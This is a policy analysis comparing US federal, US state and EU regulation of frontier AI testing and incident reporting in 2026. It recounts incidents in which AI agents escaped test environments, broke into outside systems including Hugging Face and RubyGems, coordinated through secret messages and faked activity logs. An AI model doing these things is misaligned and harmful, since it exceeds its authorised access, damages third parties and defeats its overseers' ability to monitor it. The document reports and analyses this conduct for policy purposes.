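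A statutory licensing scheme would normally have published criteria, a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. The early-access process has none of these in public view, so if it is a licence, it gives applicants unusually little protection. Because the process is formally voluntary, a developer may also struggle to find a decision it can challenge in court.

### Room for political favour

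Officials who can choose early users without published criteria can favor their friends. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an administration secretly lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but keeps it from the Democrats. In the other, a president delays one company's model while approving that of a rival in which his family has invested. The think tank, a political opponent of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it worries that no outsider could tell a legitimate decision from a corrupt one.

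Some reasons for worry are not hypothetical. The Brennan Center notes that Sacks helped delay the executive order after leaving his White House post, and that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions. Well-connected people therefore had opportunities to influence the framework, but this doesn't show that anyone has bought a place on the list of trusted partners. The government is withholding the records that might settle the question.

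Early access also has commercial value. A bank or security company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can repair its systems sooner and build products first. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" in the hope of becoming trusted partners. The advice is sensible when nobody has published the criteria for choosing partners, but this approach favours companies with good contacts in Washington.

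Foreign governments were in a similar position. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that even after the August meetings, it was unclear whether allies could become trusted partners. The temporary restriction on sharing models with UK AISI that autumn suggested that even a close ally could not count on early access.

### One official sets the standard and applies it

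In October the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that advises on science policy, criticised the power that the order gives the NSA director. According to its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a particular model meets it. The order's wording is a little less clear. Three agencies develop the benchmark together, and the director then makes "such a determination", which could refer to the threshold, the designation of a model or both. On any of these readings, no one outside the government checks the result.

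Outside experts often find errors in published tests, but they can't examine a classified one. A benchmark that is too easy would cover ordinary models and delay them for no benefit, while one that omitted a new method of attack would let a dangerous model through. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, pointed out that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. The researchers who train a model may therefore not know whether it is covered.

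The Federation proposes two changes:

- **Independent assessors.** The Defense Department would designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to act as third-party assessors. Government officials would still make the final decision.
- **Public criteria for trusted partners.** NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a company could see whether it qualified.

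The research centres already have secure buildings and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, which could be a problem in a process with only 30 days for testing. Another weakness is that the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to resist pressure from a developer, but less well placed to tell the NSA director that the agency's own standard was wrong.

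The second proposal has fewer drawbacks. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about how to break into a computer system, and a rejected company could at least argue that it met them.

Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, would have CAISI, a civilian body, run the tests. CAISI could publish a report with a confidential annex, while the NSA could keep its own secret set of tests and use them on any model that a developer submitted. Hammond warned that approval by a spy agency could make Europeans and others trust American models less. His plan would separate the testers from the intelligence agencies more fully than the Federation's would, but the public would benefit only if the White House let CAISI publish again.

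## California, New York and Illinois: laws that make developers publish and report

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The states don't test models or approve releases, whereas the federal early-access framework lets officials test new models under rules that the public can't read. Akerman, a law firm, likens the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves investors to judge them.

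### The stricter bill that California's governor vetoed

California's legislature first passed a tougher bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024. It would have required leading developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut a model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The final bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so finding such a risk would have had a legal consequence. The version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) also placed duties on cloud companies that rent out computing power for training.

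Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose a policy on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on dangerous releases. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

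### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must still publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

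A large developer must explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses whether a model has reached them, and checks its safeguards before release. It must also describe its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models that its own staff use. The law does not set any of the thresholds. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans. A company's duty to run a particular test therefore comes mainly from its own framework, and it breaks state law if it skips a test it promised there.

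Large developers have to send different information to different readers:

| What they must provide | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed every year; changes published within 30 days, with reasons |
| Release report, with summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The public | By the time a new model is released |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
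| Report of a critical safety incident | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their framework.

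The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

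In 2025, San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that California lawmakers had weakened a provision on reporting hacks before they passed the bill. Under the final wording, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone was hurt as a result.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law without punishment, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that these protections leave out thousands of junior and mid-level staff, along with freelancers, temps and board members. An engineer who maintained a company's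 test servers might not be protected, even if they were the first to notice a model escaping from those servers.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the published duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher considers this too little to deter companies as large as Anthropic. At the $20 billion in annual revenue she cites for early 2026, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

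### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one in March 2026, which follows California's law closely, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The main difference is that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin when the developer has determined that an incident occurred, so a company that takes three weeks to determine this could still meet the deadline.

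Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that New York will also have a dedicated office in its financial regulator to run the scheme, and that developers will help pay for oversight. Developers' incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* found that the final act leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

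Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they are complying with the law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Audits become compulsory in 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect. Repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The act also strengthens internal channels for whistleblowers and stops cities and counties from making their own AI rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

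An Illinois auditor will check whether a company did what it promised in its framework. This is useful because California and New York have no clear way to find out. But the auditor will not judge whether the promises were good enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but was "activating the associated safeguards" as a precaution.

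The dispute is about which safeguards those were. The framework calls for tighter security and protections against misuse when a model is rated High. It also calls for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of such a model. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research.

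Gallagher's group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had included this explanation in the safety report it published with the model. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that its own experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

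Several outside readers rejected the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode had sponsored SB 53, so it had an interest in seeing it enforced, but Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. She also notes that OpenAI conceded later in the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing long tasks without help.

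The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not announced a finding on the model.

OpenAI's interpretation is hard to reconcile with critics' accounts of the text, and it would have been more convincing if the company had published it before needing to rely on it. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. By explaining the old wording in a release document, OpenAI got much the same result without a formal change. The condition also depended on an ability that OpenAI could not measure reliably, so the company's own judgement determined whether the safeguards applied.

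A court might also find the case difficult. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a company facing a fine can argue that the law must give it fair warning of what is forbidden. If vague wording helps its defence, a company has a reason to write vaguely. A thin compliance document like Anthropic's similarly leaves the state fewer detailed promises to enforce.

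The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models hacked another company over several days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). The models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the hack does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about the earlier model. Johnston also granted that OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold was vague, because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the hack might not have involved the most severe kind.

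### What companies disclosed after the summer incidents

During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet through an unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 AI agents, copies of models working on their own, found an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

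Other companies then found incidents of their own. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test logs and found three cases where its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Its representative Kyla Guru described them to California legislators on August 10, in a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). An outside contractor had left a test connected to the internet, although the model's instructions said it had no connection. The organisations' names resembled those of the fictional targets.

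| Incident | How the public learned of it | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models hack Hugging Face, July | OpenAI announced it on July 21 | No, according to state officials |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic published its findings after the OpenAI announcement | No |
| Meta models gain unauthorised access to an outside system | Meta disclosed it around the same time | No |
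| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | Reuters reported it months later | No |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He confirmed that the state knew about the incidents from voluntary public disclosure. His office had already opened a secure portal for SB 53 reports, and after the incidents it briefed developers on when they had to use it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

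Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion, so most of the definitions of a critical incident clearly did not apply. It is less clear whether the rule on deception did. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests meant to provoke deception might not have covered this behaviour. The state would still have had to conclude that the behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agency could reasonably decide either way, but a law about loss of control should make clear whether it covers the clearest real example.

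A shorter deadline would not have helped, since New York's 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that meet a similar definition. The compute threshold is another obstacle. Guru said that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and suggested that legislators consider whether the threshold was too high.

An early report would have been the most valuable. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and Snow told legislators that the company had seen similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. If the law had required developers to report even harmless escapes from test environments, a report could have alerted the state and other developers before the agents reached Hugging Face.

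Voluntary disclosure produced a lot of information, but OpenAI controlled how much. It let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The two groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Few independent groups could have paid for that access.

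### The state sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

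OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations or OpenAI's defence.

Bonta based the case on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would need to prove 400 violations to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. It also wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, which could matter far more to the company than the money. Under the older laws, the state could demand answers about incidents that SB 53 did not require developers to report, but only after the harm was public.

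OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it lobbied against in 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but might not cover an agent that took over a website without reading anything confidential. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports a suspicion that costly monitoring would burden smaller competitors more than OpenAI. The rule could still be a good one even though OpenAI may gain from it.

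### Is disclosure enough?

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, argues that SB 53 is stronger for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define good ones. Companies' frequent revisions to their own thresholds support his argument. If California had written OpenAI's 2025 definition of dangerous cyber ability into a statute, that definition might already need replacing. Newsom's office says SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

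Publication also gives outsiders evidence they can use to challenge developers. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex only because the framework and the system card were both public. The complaint against OpenAI likewise compares what the company told the public with what it did.

Critics answer that publication can't make up for weak content. Gallagher identifies three gaps in the state laws: few minimum standards for what a framework must contain, no independent check that a company followed it, and nothing to stop the company from weakening it. Illinois will require independent checks starting in 2028. The comparison with securities law supports her point about minimum standards. Investors can rely on a company's accounts partly because an independent board, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting standards, whereas the state AI laws let each company write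 its own standards.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and Calvin says the bill would have started the work on mandatory audits earlier. They may be right about reporting, but it is less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack, since a yearly audit could easily miss a software flaw in one test environment.

The evidence so far supports public frameworks more than incident reporting. Outsiders can compare a developer's published promises with the model it releases, even if they can't force a ruling. But all the summer's known incidents began inside laboratories before release, where outsiders can't see what happens. Under the current definitions, the state depends on what companies choose to tell it about this stage. Legislators could widen those definitions without setting any technical standards.

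### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several ways to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission then asked whether it could use its powers to override those laws. In December 2025, California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected to the inquiry (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

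President Trump also signed an executive order that month to discourage state AI rules. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, any challenge would need further agency action or a court case, perhaps on the ground that a state law obstructs trade between states. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, its proposal contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

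Congress has not passed such a law, so SB 53 remains in force and the other two acts are due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois adopted its audit requirement more than three months after the White House proposal. Some opponents of state rules want stronger federal ones instead. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who doesn't regret opposing SB 1047, has called for a federal AI safety institute with regulatory powers. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener has suggested SB 53 as the national standard. New York's law already allows its new office to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them, the published frameworks would become voluntary promises again, and the main federal check on them would be the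 law against deceiving consumers.

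## The EU AI Act: compulsory evaluation that the developer carries out

The EU's AI Act makes testing a legal duty, although the developer still runs most of the tests. This goes further than the American state laws, which make a developer keep the promises in its own safety framework. The Act has two sets of testing rules. The first covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their developers will have to complete a check called a conformity assessment before sale, but the EU has postponed that duty until December 2027 at the earliest.

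### Which models count as a systemic risk

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* quotes a definition of systemic risk as a risk that comes from the special abilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

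A model can enter this category because it crosses the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or because the Commission designates it. The Commission's criteria include the model's benchmark results, size, number of users and reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

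A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the full duties apply unless the Commission accepts that the model is an exception. Article 55 of the Act sets out four of them:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers act as attackers;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
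- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 55 sets no pass mark and does not specify how many tests are enough or how low a risk must be. A developer does not need official permission to release a model.

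### The Code of Practice

A voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), answers some of those questions. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its Safety and Security chapter as independent experts appointed by the Commission. Two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to a much wider group of developers.

A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework similar to those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the framework covers the events that trigger an evaluation, the categories of risk, the planned safeguards and who in the company is responsible. Every signatory must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. The Code can therefore require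 a company to test for dangers that its own framework omits. OpenAI's framework, for example, leaves political persuasion to the company's ordinary usage rules.

The company still sets the levels of risk it considers acceptable. If a model exceeds them, the company has promised to add safeguards or hold the model back. The Seoul pledge had a similar structure, but under the AI Act a regulator can ask for the evidence and fine a company that withholds it.

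The developer puts the evidence in a model report for the AI Office. In the report, the developer must justify the decision to release the model, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples could show a regulator, for example, that a model scored badly on a weapons test because it misread the format of the questions. The score alone would make that model look safe.

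Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The first applies if the company has shown that the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, and the second if the company can't find a suitable evaluator after a reasonable search. A company can't use the first exception if the new model scores noticeably higher than the earlier one on the relevant benchmarks, so its most capable new model would rarely qualify.

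Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Microsoft also signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Meta must still comply with Article 55, even though it refused to sign the Code. The Commission suggests that companies that have not signed use a "gap analysis" to show that they comply, comparing their own measures with those in the Code.

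### One model from notification to market

The model from the earlier example, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about 64 days of training. We assume its developer has signed the Code.

1. **Notification.** Training at a steady rate, the model would cross 10²⁵ FLOP after about 18 days. But the two-week deadline runs from the moment the developer knows that the model will cross the line, which is normally when it plans the training run. The notice may therefore be due before training starts.
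2. **Framework.** The developer has four weeks from the notice to complete its framework, and then five business days to give the AI Office access to it.
3. **Tests during development.** The developer runs lighter tests at points that it chose in advance, for example after a certain amount of training.
4. **Full assessment.** Before release, staff and outside evaluators test the model for the four dangers and any others that the developer has identified. The developer compares the results with its own limits and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
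5. **Release.** The AI Office must receive the model report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one.
6. **After release.** The developer monitors how people use the model. If it is among the company's most capable models, the report needs an update at least every six months.

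The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The fifth step does not require the AI Office's approval, and officials may receive the complete results after customers have started using the model. They can learn about the model earlier through "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal talks between the AI Office and developers. European officials therefore have a legal right to more information than American officials do, but the voluntary American early-access framework may give American officials access to a model sooner.

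### What the Commission can do with the results

Developers had a year to adjust before the Commission could compel them to do anything. In European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and plans to use formal powers when they are not sufficient. It has four:

| Article | Power | How it works |
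|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The Commission can fine a developer for a false, incomplete or misleading answer |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The Commission can demand access and appoint independent experts, either because the documents do not settle whether the developer complied or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require measures | The developer may have to fix a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
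| 101 | Impose fines | The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fixed sum of €15 million sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For larger companies, including the largest developers, 3% of turnover is more than €15 million.

Before requiring measures, the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can then make these commitments binding. A further regulation, in force since August 10, covers how developers must provide access for an evaluation and how they can defend themselves before a fine. Under it, developers can see the case file and answer preliminary findings in writing. Anthropic had none of these protections when the US Commerce Department restricted its models in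 June.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission first used its powers on August 24, 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), by a lawyer who represents developers, describes the documents, titled "Simple request for information". More than 30 companies received one. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, reports that most of the requests went to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

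OpenAI and Anthropic were in contact with the AI Office, and both had voluntarily handed over documents after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Commission confirmed the requests in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25. It had asked both companies about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response. Members of the scientific panel helped write the questions.

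The duty to report incidents has also had its first tests. OpenAI filed a report about agents that had used a public wiki as a message board. The Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had the report but would not disclose when it had arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay". In a separate incident in May, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and reached RubyGems, a public library of software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted the report the Act required for that incident.

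The European reporting duty is broader than California's. California officials found that state law did not require a report even for the attack on Hugging Face. The broader duty still helps only if companies comply. The public learned of the RubyGems attack on September 11, four months after it happened, when outside researchers published their findings.

That same day, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The only formal steps in these accounts are requests for information, with no fines, restrictions or recalls. By September 10, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model in the spring, before the Commission could demand it, so the tests are weak evidence that the Commission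 has used its power to evaluate models.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the requests a necessary first step but insufficient to enforce the Act. A regulator needs facts to justify a fine that the developer will probably challenge in court, and four months is a short time to gather them. The RubyGems case will be more revealing, because the Commission has already acknowledged the missing report. If it takes no action, other developers will have less reason to report incidents that nobody else has noticed.

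### Does the Act apply to a model that is still in testing?

The summer's incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers them. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, focused on when a company puts something on the market.

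The Commission maintains that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act's text partly supports this. Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that come from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and the duty to notify can arise before the model exists. Both provisions would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model before its release. An internal model may also count as being on the market if the company relies on it for an essential service.

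The Commission's case is therefore fairly strong for a model that a company intends to sell in Europe, or whose earlier versions are already on sale there. It is weaker for an experimental model that nobody plans to release. No court has ruled on the question.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, its toughest power, recalling a model, would be of little use after an accident in a laboratory if customers never had the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a developer could also say it had shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators specify the precautions they might require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem. Such precautions would address how the company runs its tests, which is where these incidents began.

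### High-risk systems and the conformity assessment

The Act's second route depends on what a system is for, regardless of how much compute went into it. A system is generally high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if it has one of the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, border control and the operation of critical infrastructure. A company can avoid the high-risk category if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task, but the company must document its reasons.

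A conformity assessment is a check of the system against the Act's requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Act requires testing before sale, against measures and thresholds that suit the system's purpose and that the developer has defined beforehand. A company selling a hiring tool would have to decide before testing what error rate it could accept and whether that rate could be higher for some groups of applicants. The Act sets no figure for the error rate or for the difference between groups.

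Either the developer or an outside assessor carries out the assessment, depending on the type of system. The outside assessor is a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products. The developer pays for its work.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including hiring, education and credit | The developer |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow official technical standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
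| Biometric systems for which such standards are missing or only partly followed | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever must assess the product under existing law, often a notified body |

A developer that certifies its own system checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documents show the system complies, and that it built the system as those documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the symbol found on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

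After the sale, the developer must collect data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written monitoring plan. If the system no longer complies, the developer must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The developer must also report any serious incident to the national authority within 15 days. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

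Companies do not yet have to do any of this. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives both new dates). The dates moved mainly because the technical standards were late. National governments weren't ready either. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for market surveillance (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

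### Is self-assessment too weak?

Critics of the Act's approach to frontier models object that the developer chooses the tests, sets the limits and judges the results. Outside evaluators are supposed to correct for this, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often get limited access and little information or time. The Code asks for "appropriate" access without defining it, though it gives examples, including a model's written reasoning, its internal signals and a version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator could cite these examples in a dispute, but a developer could still argue that a particular test didn't need them.

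Defenders can reply that the AI Office receives the developer's report, can repeat the tests and can fine a company that misleads it. Tax collection works similarly. People calculate their own tax, and the risk of an audit keeps most of them reasonably honest. Both systems need enough auditors. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. They may have to deal with dozens of models above the compute line, and each report may cover four or more kinds of danger.

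The Code also tries to make self-assessment more reliable by dividing responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a signatory must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the process works. Banking and other industries where mistakes have serious consequences divide the work in much the same way, so that the people launching a product are not the only ones checking it. This should catch honest mistakes, but it offers less protection if the chief executive wants to release a model and everyone involved works for the chief executive.

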